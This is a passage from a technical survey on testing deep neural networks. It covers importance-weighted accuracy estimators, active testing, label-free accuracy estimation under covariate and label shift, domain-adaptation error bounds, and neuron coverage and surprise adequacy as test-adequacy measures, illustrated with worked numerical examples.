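A tester can also give each input its own chance of selection, based on its selection score. The estimate then has to count each result in inverse proportion to that chance. Let zᵢ be 1 if the network is wrong on input i and 0 if it is right, and let N be the size of the operational set. Three standard estimators of the error rate, with sums over the n labelled inputs, are:

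- Hansen–Hurwitz: (1/n) Σ zᵢ/(N qᵢ)
- Horvitz–Thompson: (1/N) Σ zᵢ/πᵢ
- Hájek: (Σ zᵢ/πᵢ) / (Σ 1/πᵢ)

The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is for draws with replacement. On each draw, input i has probability qᵢ. Under uniform random sampling qᵢ would be 1/N, so N qᵢ is how many times likelier the input is to be drawn. The estimator divides each error by this ratio, so an error on an input that was five times as likely counts for one fifth. The expected value of each term is Σ qᵢ × zᵢ/(N qᵢ), summed over the whole set. The qᵢ cancel, leaving the true error rate, so the estimate is unbiased however good or bad the scores are.

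The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is for samples without repeats. Here πᵢ is the probability that input i is in the sample, and 1/πᵢ is the number of inputs it represents. In the worked example, each labelled uncertain input had a 100/1,000 chance of being sampled and represents 10 inputs, while each confident one had a 100/9,000 chance and represents 90. The estimated number of errors is 40 × 10 + 1 × 90 = 490, which again gives an accuracy of 95.1%.

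Hájek's version helps when the number of inputs sampled from each group is random. Suppose a computer includes each uncertain input with probability 1/10 and each confident one with probability 1/90, and picks 110 uncertain and 90 confident inputs. The network is wrong on 44 of the uncertain inputs and 1 of the confident ones. The sample stands for 110 × 10 + 90 × 90 = 9,200 inputs instead of 10,000. Horvitz–Thompson gives an accuracy of 94.7% if the tester estimates the error rate and subtracts it from 100%, but 86.7% if the tester counts correct answers directly. Hájek divides by 9,200 and gives 94.2% either way. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) describes Hájek's version as accepting a small bias in return for a much lower variance when the inclusion probabilities are very unequal.

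### Choosing inputs one at a time

In active testing, the tester labels inputs one by one and can use each new label to adjust the sampling probabilities for the next draw. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived an unbiased estimator for this kind of sampling, called the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE).

Let M be the number of labels, qₘ the probability of the input chosen at step m, and ℓₘ its loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. At step m, the m − 1 inputs already labelled can't be chosen again. Dividing the new loss by N qₘ therefore estimates only the contribution of the inputs that remain. Adding the losses already known gives an unbiased estimate of the whole error rate:

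aₘ = ℓₘ/(N qₘ) + (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ₋₁)/N

A plain average of these M estimates is unbiased but counts early labels more than late ones. If the tester draws 200 inputs from a pool of 300 with equal chances, the first has a weight of 1.66 and the last 0.34. LURE averages the aₘ in different proportions to remove this imbalance. The result simplifies to:

LURE = (1/M) Σ vₘℓₘ

vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

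There are N − m + 1 inputs left at step m, so (N − m + 1)qₘ is the chosen input's selection probability divided by its probability under uniform sampling. If the two probabilities are equal, the last bracket is zero and the weight is 1. The weight is below 1 for inputs more likely to be chosen than under uniform sampling, and above 1 for those less likely. The factor (N − M)/(N − m) shrinks the correction as the sample covers more of the pool. When M = N, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exact.

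If each draw in the running example were equally likely to come from either group, an uncertain input would have a weight of about 0.22 on the first of 200 draws, and a confident one about 1.78.

The standard error of LURE is harder to calculate because each draw can depend on earlier labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses from one run. The resulting nominal 95% intervals for the estimation error contained the true value 88% of the time. The method has not been proven valid, because resampling ignores the dependence between draws.

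### What a poor selection score costs

A poor selection score leaves a weighted estimate unbiased but can greatly increase its variance. If the tester knew every loss in advance, choosing inputs with probability proportional to their losses would reduce the variance to zero. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) replaces the unknown loss with its expected value, which for accuracy is the probability that the network is wrong. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) argues for the square root of the expected squared loss, which for accuracy is the square root of that probability.

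The difference is large in the running example, even if the tester knows both error rates exactly. With 200 independent draws and the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, drawing in proportion to the probability of error sends 82% of the labels to uncertain inputs. The standard error is 1.53 points, exactly the same as with random sampling, because the heavy weights on the few confident errors cancel the whole benefit. Drawing in proportion to the square root of that probability sends 41% of them there and lowers the standard error to 1.03 points.

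Now suppose an overconfident tester takes 99% of the draws from the uncertain group. About 98% of the time, the sample contains no confident errors and the estimated accuracy is around 96%. In the other 2%, the sample contains a confident error with a weight of 90, which lowers the estimate by 45 points. The average over many samples is still 95.1%, but the standard error is 6.4 points, and most single samples don't reveal it. Guerriero and colleagues saw similar spikes in one of their methods when it sampled confident mispredictions.

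A simple protection is to make some of the draws completely at random. If one draw in ten is random, the standard error in this example falls from 6.4 to 2.0 points. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove a general bound. If every remaining input always has a chance of at least β/N, the variance of LURE is at most

(1/(βM)) × N/(N − M + 1) × (average squared loss)

For right-or-wrong answers, the average squared loss is just the error rate. The bound grows without limit as β approaches zero.

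The guarantee fails altogether when an input's selection probability is zero, because no weight can make up for an input that can never be sampled. Farquhar and colleagues show that LURE then leaves out exactly the losses of the excluded inputs. If the tester in the example samples only uncertain inputs, the estimated accuracy settles at 96.0%, however many of them are labelled. That is only 0.9 points too high, but the tester cannot tell this from the labels. If the network were wrong on 10% of the confident inputs, its true accuracy would be 87.0% and the estimate would still be 96.0%.

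Labelling only the inputs with the highest selection scores has the same flaw. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning such a ranking into selection probabilities, or picking the top-ranked input on most draws and a random input on the rest.

### From the pool to later inputs

All these guarantees apply to the pool, the operational set from which the tester draws. Berrada and colleagues note that a random sample of the pool gives an unbiased estimate for a wider population only if the pool came from that population.

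If the pool is a random sample of the wider population, the extra uncertainty is small. Farquhar and colleagues add a term for it, the variance of the loss divided by N. For 10,000 independent inputs and an accuracy of 95.1%, this corresponds to a standard error of about 0.2 points. The standard error can be much larger if the inputs come in clusters. For example, ten thousand video frames from five car journeys can support a precise estimate for those frames, but they cover only five journeys.

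Inputs that arrive later may also come from a different distribution. Suppose the uncertain share in the example rises from 10% to 20% next month, while the error rate within each group stays the same. Accuracy falls to 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 99% = 91.2%. The tester can calculate this from the old labels and the new group sizes. If the error rate among confident inputs also rises from 1% to 5%, accuracy falls to 88.0%, but the same calculation still gives 91.2%. The tester could correct this estimate only with new labels or an assumption about how the data have changed.

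## What can be proved when no inputs are labelled

Without labels from the target data, a tester can estimate accuracy only by assuming something about how the target data differ from the source data. Some assumptions are strong enough to determine the accuracy, while others give only an upper limit on the error rate.

### Why inputs alone are not enough

Suppose the tester has unlimited data and knows the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the source, P_S(x, y), and the distribution of inputs in the target, P_T(x), but not the target's labelling rule, P_T(y|x). In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that the tester can find the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the data and the tester's assumptions leave exactly one possible labelling rule.

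1. If only one rule is possible, the tester can calculate the accuracy. The rule gives the probability that the classifier is right on each input, and the average over the target inputs is the accuracy.
2. If two rules, A and B, are both possible, they give different probabilities on some target inputs. Build a classifier that answers 0 wherever A makes class 1 likelier than B does, and 1 wherever A makes it less likely.
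3. That classifier is less accurate under A than under B. The available data are the same in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate for both and must be wrong in at least one.

The proof picks a classifier to suit the two rules. A particular network might have the same accuracy under both, for example if switching from one rule to the other added as many errors on dark photographs as it removed on bright ones, but a tester without labels cannot know this. Garg and colleagues also point out that anyone who knew P_T(y|x) could build the best possible classifier for the target, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as building that classifier.

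More unlabelled inputs do not help. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, proved a similar result for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. Suppose we don't know whether a rare disease occurs in a certain group of patients. A method that has to be safe in both cases must list the disease for many of those patients, so its label sets are needlessly long if the disease never occurs there.

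### Two accuracies from the same data

The problem arises even with a single yes-or-no feature x. Suppose a model predicts class 1 when x = 1 and class 0 when x = 0. In the source data, half the cases belong to each class, and x = 1 for 90% of class 1 and 20% of class 0. The model is therefore 85% accurate on the source data, and x = 1 in 55% of source cases. In the target data, x = 1 in 76% of cases.

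Under label shift, the 90% and 20% still apply, and only the share of class 1, π, has changed. Solving 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.76 gives π = 0.8, so the model's accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%.

Under covariate shift, the probability of each class given x stays fixed. In the source, 81.8% of cases with x = 1 belong to class 1, and 88.9% of cases with x = 0 belong to class 0. The accuracy on the test data is therefore 0.76 × 81.8% + 0.24 × 88.9% = 83.5%.

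| Assumption | Right answers among 7,600 cases with x = 1 | Right answers among 2,400 cases with x = 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 7,200 | 1,600 | 88.0% |
| Covariate shift | 6,218 | 2,133 | 83.5% |

For the same unlabelled data, accuracy has risen by 3 points under one assumption and fallen by 1.5 points under the other. If neither holds, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

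Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can work for every kind of shift. In a similar example with bell-shaped distributions, they state that covariate shift and label shift imply different error rates for every classifier. A sign error in their derivation makes this claim too strong. The difference between the two error rates can be positive or negative, so it is zero for some classifiers. In the example above, a model that always answers 1 would be more accurate under label shift (80% against 65%), and one that always answers 0 would be more accurate under covariate shift (35% against 20%). Their conclusion still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the error rates differ.

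Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. If x were 1 in 95% of target cases, label shift would require class 1 to make up 107% of them, which is impossible. But covariate shift is compatible with any share of x = 1. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) lists covariate shift among the assumptions that observable data cannot directly test.

A few labels can distinguish the two assumptions if the tester labels cases where they disagree most. Among cases with x = 0, the model is right 67% of the time under label shift and 89% under covariate shift. Labelling 50 of these cases would distinguish the two more than 95% of the time. Using overall accuracy to distinguish them about as reliably would take almost a thousand labels drawn at random from the whole target.

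*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* shows the same difficulty on data from a music-streaming service, using a model that predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database error replaces some people's activity with zeros, which does not make them more likely to leave. The researchers simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of departing subscribers the model identifies with the share of its predicted departures that are correct.

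| Cause of the lower activity | Error if the tester assumes no change | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database error | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. Optimal transport assumes that only the way inputs are recorded has changed, so it matches each target input to a labelled source input and copies the label. Each method did well when its assumption held and worse than no correction when it did not. The researchers propose getting the missing information from outside the model's inputs, such as from logs that show whether a database operation failed.

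### Importance weighting under covariate shift

If the labelling rule is the same in source and target, the tester can reuse the source labels. Importance weighting counts each labelled source input according to how much more common it is in the target:

accuracy ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · 1[M(xᵢ) = yᵢ], where w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x)

The bracket is 1 when the model M is right and 0 when it is wrong. In the example, a source case with x = 1 has weight 0.76/0.55 ≈ 1.382, and one with x = 0 has weight 0.24/0.45 ≈ 0.533. Out of 1,000 source cases, the model is right on 450 with x = 1 and 400 with x = 0, so the estimated accuracy is (450 × 1.382 + 400 × 0.533)/1,000 = 83.5%.

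This weighting uses the same arithmetic as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator for unequal sampling probabilities, but the tester has to estimate the weights instead of calculating them from probabilities they chose and know exactly. The source must also contain every kind of input that occurs in the target, because no weight can make up for a missing one.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows how badly a classifier can fail under covariate shift without such overlap. For example, suppose twelve points alternate between source and target along a line, with all six source points labelled 0 and all six target points labelled 1. No point appears in both sets, so each point can still have one fixed label, as covariate shift assumes. As more points are added, the source and target become almost impossible to tell apart by position. Yet with the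 original twelve, a classifier with a single cut-off that is perfect on the source points is wrong on at least five of the six target points.

Photographs and sentences rarely repeat exactly, so real data sets are more like these alternating points than the yes-or-no example. A tester therefore has to assume that similar inputs have similar labels, and estimate the weights from some summary of the inputs. A common method is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If there are equal numbers of each, an input that this classifier gives a 0.8 probability of coming from the target gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

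This works poorly if the second classifier relies on an easy but irrelevant clue. The metal tokens in the pneumonia X-rays, for example, would let it identify the hospital almost perfectly. Nearly all the source X-rays would then get a weight close to zero, and a few odd ones would dominate the estimate. Even a simple shift between two bell curves can produce weights with infinite variance.

### Mandoline: weighting by chosen features

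*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the problem by having the tester specify which features matter. The tester writes slicing functions, short programs that sort inputs into groups, for example by whether a film review contains the word "not" or whether a photograph is blurry. Mandoline computes the weights from how often each combination of the functions' outputs occurs in the source and target data. It ignores everything else about the inputs, including any irrelevant clues.

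This method requires a new assumption, that the slices capture every change that affects accuracy. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that has three parts. The first depends on relevant changes that the slices miss, and the second on mistakes in the slicing functions that the tester has not corrected for. The third comes from limited data and is the only part that shrinks with more data, in proportion to 1/√n.

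The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points for three of their experiments.

| Shift | No correction | Best standard weighting | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, from 1% blurry to 30% blurry | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments mentioning different social groups | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs from more varied sources | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

In the first two experiments, the team created the shift by changing the proportions of the groups it used as slices, so the main assumption was true by design. The sentence-pair experiment was a harder test. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the team defined the slices using only each model's predictions and uncertainty. Mandoline's largest error across eight models was 5.9 points, compared with at least 14.6 for the standard methods.

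In another experiment, the estimate depended heavily on the choice of slices. The target, HANS, contained only sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. With one slice for this overlap, the estimate's error was 16.9 points. It fell to 11.8, 6.9, 5.9 and then 0.6 as the team added more slices. The team used the target labels to measure these errors. A tester without them would have five different estimates and no way to tell which was best. The team had also moved 1% of the labelled HANS examples into the source, so even this result needed some target labels.

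### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the tester needs the new class frequencies. The model's errors distort the obvious estimate, which is the share of inputs the model assigns to each class. In the example, the model predicts class 1 for 76% of target cases, while the true share is 80%.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, correct this with the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer to each true class. If the inputs within each class look the same in source and target, so do the model's answers to them. For every predicted class i,

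share of target predictions that are i = Σⱼ P_S(predicts i | true class j) × (target share of class j)

The tester measures the left-hand side on the unlabelled target and the probabilities on the labelled source, which leaves one equation and one unknown for each class. The calculation of π = 0.8 above was the two-class version. To get the accuracy, the tester then weights each source case by its class's share of the target divided by that class's share of the source. In the two-class example, the weights are 1.6 for class 1 and 0.4 for class 0, so the accuracy is 0.5 × 1.6 × 90% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 80% = 88%.

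The model does not need to be accurate or calibrated. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true class frequencies as the data grow, under three conditions:

- The shift is pure label shift.
- Every class in the target also occurs in the source.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, which means that the equations have a single solution.

A tester can check the last condition on source data. It fails if the model cannot distinguish some of the classes, and the estimates become unstable well before that point. In the example, an error of 1 point in the measured 76% would change π by 1.4 points. If the model instead predicted class 1 for 55% of class 1 inputs and 50% of class 0 inputs, the same error would change π by 20 points.

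Judging whether the other two conditions hold requires knowledge of the setting. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Label shift is a reasonable assumption if pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months. If the extra cases come from a new virus with a different appearance, the correction will give a precise but wrong answer.

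Reducing each output to a single predicted class discards information. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this approach with alternatives that use the model's full probabilities, either in a "soft" confusion matrix or by maximum likelihood, which finds the class frequencies that make the target outputs most probable. These alternatives also assume label shift.

### A bound with one unmeasurable term

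A tester who can't justify covariate shift or label shift might settle for an upper limit on the error rate. The classic result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be a set of classifiers, such as all those with a given design, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on source and target. With unlimited data, every h in H satisfies

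ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between the pair's disagreement rates on source and target. It equals half the paper's HΔH-divergence. Calculating D requires no labels, because it depends only on the classifiers' answers. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error for any single classifier in H, and h* is the classifier that achieves it.

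The proof takes three steps:

1. On the target, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus how often h and h* disagree.
2. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus D.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives ε_S(h) + D + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms are λ.

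In the running example, let H contain the four possible classifiers of a yes-or-no feature x, which output x, the opposite of x, always 0, or always 1. The model's source error is 15%. D is 21 points because the model disagrees with "always 0" whenever x = 1, which happens in 55% of source cases and 76% of target cases. The table adds a third possibility, in which every target label is the opposite of x.

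| Target labels | Model's true error | Source error + D | λ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 12% | 36% | 27% | 63% |
| Covariate shift | 16.5% | 36% | 31.5% | 67.5% |
| Always the opposite of x | 100% | 36% | 74% | 110% |

The part the tester can measure is 36% in every row, although the true error ranges from 12% to 100%. Only λ differs, and calculating it requires target labels. The bound is loose even in this tiny example. For neural networks it is usually useless, because D is determined by the worst pair of classifiers in a huge set and is often close to 100 points.

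### The disagreement-discrepancy bound

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get a much tighter bound by considering only the network under test. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as their disagreement rate on the target minus that on the source. If one classifier is the network and the other is the true labelling rule, their disagreement rate is the network's error rate, so the discrepancy is exactly how much the network's error rises from source to target.

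Nobody knows the true rule on the target, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a substitute, which they call a critic, to make the discrepancy as large as possible. The procedure is:

1. Pass the source and target inputs through the network and keep either its internal features or its raw class scores.
2. Train a linear critic on these numbers to give the same answers as the network on source inputs and different answers on target inputs.
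3. Repeat with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
4. Add that discrepancy to the network's source error, plus a margin for limited data.

Training a critic to disagree with the network is difficult when there are more than two classes, and earlier researchers had used formulas that could reward the critic for agreeing. Rosenfeld and Garg's formula trains the critic to score the network's answer lower than the average of the other classes.

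With n_S source inputs, n_T target inputs and an allowed failure probability δ, the margin is

√((n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

Suppose a network has a source error of 10%, and its best critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 27% of target inputs, a difference of 25 points. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the margin is 3.4 points. The bound on target error is then 10 + 25 + 3.4 = 38.4%, so target accuracy should be at least 61.6%. With only 68 target inputs, as in one of the team's tests, the margin would be almost 19 points.

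The bound is "almost" provable because the proof assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling rule. Apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so no one can confirm it without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that it is reasonable because true labels are not chosen to make a particular network fail, whereas the critic is trained for that purpose. If training the critic does not produce a simple rule that fits the source and makes the network fail on the target, such a failure is unlikely.

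In the yes-or-no example, the best critic is "always 0", and with unlimited data the bound is 36%. The bound holds under label shift and covariate shift, but it fails when every target label is the opposite of x, because the true error then rises by 85 points and the critic's discrepancy is only 21 points.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image collections with many kinds of shift. They compared it with four earlier label-free estimates, including average thresholded confidence, which counts the inputs whose confidence exceeds a cut-off set on source data. The table covers networks trained without the method described below it.

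| Method | Average estimation error (points) | Share of tests in which accuracy was at least as high as stated |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier estimates | 6.7–10.6 | 12–30% |
| Bound, critic uses class scores | 15.0 | 98.9% |
| Bound, critic uses all features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Class scores, without the margin | 8.3 | 75.6% |

The earlier methods aim for the most accurate estimate rather than a safe one, so even a good method would overstate accuracy about half the time. These methods overstated it in at least 70% of tests. The percentages imply that the bound with class scores failed in only one of 90 tests, although many of those tests shared the same images.

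The exception is domain-adversarial training, which is designed to make the network's features look alike in source and target. A critic that uses these features can hardly behave differently on the two, so its discrepancy stays small even if the network is often wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this weakness from their condition. The bound with class scores held in only 75% of tests on such networks.

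Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tried to make the bound less pessimistic. When source and target overlap, the original method trains the critic to agree on some inputs and disagree on similar ones. Mishra and Liu reduce the reward for disagreement on target inputs that resemble source inputs. In their tests with class scores, this cut the average estimation error from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the bound also held in fewer tests, 93.4% instead of 98.9%. With δ set to 0.01, the theory allows the bound to fail in about 1% of tests, so a failure rate of 6.6% suggests that the extra assumption about overlapping inputs is sometimes false.

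Both versions assume that the source and target share one labelling rule. When the email provider's staff reclassified newsletters as spam in March, the mail did not change, so no critic could disagree with the filter more in March than in February. The bound would stay at February's error rate plus the margin, however many newsletters the filter got wrong. Mishra and Liu show that a bound that allows the rule to change must include λ again.

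### The state of the theory in late 2026

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, improves the classic type of bound but cannot remove λ. In that bound, the source error of h* counts towards λ, and the source error of the model under test comes on top. Stavropoulos shows that the separate source-error term is unnecessary for a suitably trained model. The new quantity, shift multiaccuracy error, compares a model h with every classifier f in the set H:

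SMAE = the largest value over f of [rate at which h and f disagree on the target − error rate of f on the source]

It needs source labels but no target labels. For the classifier h* with the lowest combined error, the disagreement with h on the target is at most SMAE + ε_S(h*). Adding the target error of h* gives

ε_T(h) ≤ SMAE + λ

In the yes-or-no example, SMAE is 26 points. The largest value comes from "always 0", which disagrees with the model on 76% of target cases and is wrong on 50% of source cases. The bound falls from 63% to 53% under label shift and from 67.5% to 57.5% under covariate shift. When every target label is the opposite of x, the bound is 100%, which equals the true error, so no bound based on SMAE + λ could be lower in that case.

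Stavropoulos mainly aims to train new models, and uses SMAE as a training target. In related work on testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm may decline to produce a model if it cannot guarantee how well its training will carry over. It must produce one when the source and target inputs have the same distribution, even if their labels differ. An algorithm given February's labelled mail and March's unlabelled mail would therefore have to produce a model, and λ would have to cover every error caused by the new rule on newsletters.

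## Experiments on coverage as a measure of test adequacy

A tester without target labels can still check how thorough the original test set was. For ordinary programs, engineers use code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that run at least once during testing. Tests provide no evidence about instructions that never ran, so a bug in a branch that runs only for one particular input will go unnoticed until a test uses that input. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) mentions a standard that requires 100% statement coverage for the most critical software.

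Code coverage is useless for neural networks because almost every input runs the same code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that ten random inputs ran all the code in each of 15 networks. They proposed measuring coverage of neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit in a layer that turns the numbers it receives from the previous layer into a single output.

### Counting active neurons

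Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

NC = (neurons with output above t for some test input) / (all neurons)

Suppose a small network has four neurons and the test set has three inputs, which produce these outputs:

| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
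| D | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With t = 0.5, the inputs cover A, B and D, so neuron coverage is 75%. It is 50% with t = 0.75 and 100% with t = 0. With t = 0.75, Pei and colleagues' ten random inputs covered 0.3% to 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network.

Ma and colleagues proposed a finer measure, k-multisection coverage. They record each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divide that range into k equal sections, and count the sections that the test inputs reach:

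KMNC = (sections reached) / (k × number of neurons)

Suppose all four neurons ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and k = 4. The test inputs reach two sections for A, two for B, one for C and three for D. They cover 8 of the 16 sections, or 50%.

A companion measure, boundary coverage, is the fraction of regions outside the neurons' training ranges that the test inputs reach. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its range and one above it. If a fourth input drove A's output to 1.1, boundary coverage would rise from 0 to 1/8, or 12.5%, but A's multisection coverage would not change.

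### Surprise adequacy

These counts don't measure how far an output lies outside the training range. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) instead measure how much an input's neuron outputs differ from those of the training data. They call the list of neuron outputs for an input x its activation trace, α(x).

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces lie around α(x). It places a small bell-shaped curve K on each of the N training traces and averages their heights at α(x):

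f(x) = (1/N) Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

For a classifier, the sum covers only training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as x. A density of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9.

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) takes three steps:

1. Among training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as x, find the one whose trace is nearest to α(x). Call the distance a.
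2. From that training input, find the nearest one in any other class. Call this distance b.
3. Calculate DSA(x) = a/b.

For example, the network might classify a new photograph as a cat. If the nearest cat in the training data is 2 units away, and that cat is 5 units from the nearest non-cat, DSA is 2/5 = 0.4. If the photograph were 6 units from its nearest cat and the second distance were still 5, DSA would be 6/5 = 1.2.

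Surprise coverage is calculated for a whole test set. The tester picks an upper bound U, divides the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets, and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one test input. With U = 2 and n = 10, inputs with DSA of 0.3, 0.35 and 1.1 fall into two buckets, so coverage is 20%. The bound is necessary because surprise has no maximum, and inputs with very high surprise may be irrelevant. For example, a photograph of a traffic sign would have high surprise for an animal classifier but would be a poor test input.

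Kim, Feldt and Yoo tested whether surprise could identify adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. A detector based on surprise separated them from ordinary images with an AUC of up to 1.00 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.945 on CIFAR-10. This shows that surprise responds to one artificial kind of error. Testers also use surprise as a selection score, as Zhang and colleagues did.

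### Whether errors raise coverage

If coverage measures how well a test set exposes errors, adding inputs that the network gets wrong should raise it. Ma and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial digits to the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set. For one small network, LeNet-4, the most effective attack raised k-multisection coverage (k = 10,000) from 39.7% to 52.3% and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. They concluded that higher coverage may mean a higher chance of finding defects.

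But the enlarged set also had twice as many inputs. An input can reach only one section per neuron, so the number of inputs limits k-multisection coverage. In a similar experiment on ImageNet, Ma and colleagues used 5,000 photographs and 10,000 sections per neuron, so the original set could not have covered more than 50%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this limit to 100%. Coverage for ResNet-50 rose from 22.8% to between 29.3% and 29.6%, and the increase in the number of inputs alone might explain this.

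Boundary coverage has no such ceiling, but how much it rose depended on the attack. For another network, VGG-19, it rose from 2.8% to 8.7% with one attack, but only to 2.9% with another that makes very small changes.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of errors on coverage from the effect of extra inputs. From 5,000 texts that a language model classified correctly, they made one set of altered texts that the model still got right and another that it got wrong. In their example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" was harmless, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed the model's answer. The table shows how much each set raised coverage for decoder-only models, which write text one word or word fragment at a time.

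| Measure | Rise from harmless changes (points) | Rise from errors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |

Averaged over all the measures and model types, errors raised coverage by only 0.32 points more than harmless changes did. Many of the individual differences were statistically significant, so errors do have some effect. But a tester who sees coverage rise by 22 points cannot tell whether the new inputs contain 5,000 errors or none.

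### Whether raising coverage finds errors

A tester might also deliberately raise coverage to find more errors. DeepXplore alters images to make several networks disagree, and it can try to activate new neurons at the same time. In three runs on MNIST, adding the coverage goal reduced the number of disagreements it found by 10–14%. In the first run, coverage rose from 69.4% to 70.6%, and disagreements fell from 871 to 776.

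Pei and colleagues argue that the remaining disagreements were more diverse, but they measured diversity as the average distance between each altered image and its original. A higher average means that the images changed more, not necessarily that they revealed more kinds of error.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a much larger test. They took two standard methods of making adversarial examples and added a term that evens out the outputs within a layer, so that more neurons exceed the threshold. They varied the strength of this term, the layers it affected, the method and the network to produce 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images for eight networks. They correlated neuron coverage with three properties of these test sets.

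| Property | Strong positive correlations, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that caused an error | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images looked, by automatic measures | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible outputs | 3 | 21 |

This is strong evidence against using coverage as a target when generating tests. It is weaker evidence about coverage in general, because all the test sets came from attacks and Harel-Canada and colleagues raised coverage in only one way. They report a lack of correlation, but do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

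Earlier work had suggested the same. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the promising early results. When researchers divide a network's behaviour into many fine regions, adversarial examples exist almost everywhere, while natural inputs are very sparse. A method that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find errors in almost any region, so its success is due more to the search than to the coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title, where robustness means resistance to adversarial changes.

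Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided generation with ordinary gradient-based attacks, which calculate the changes to an input that most mislead the network. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the coverage-guided method was less effective.

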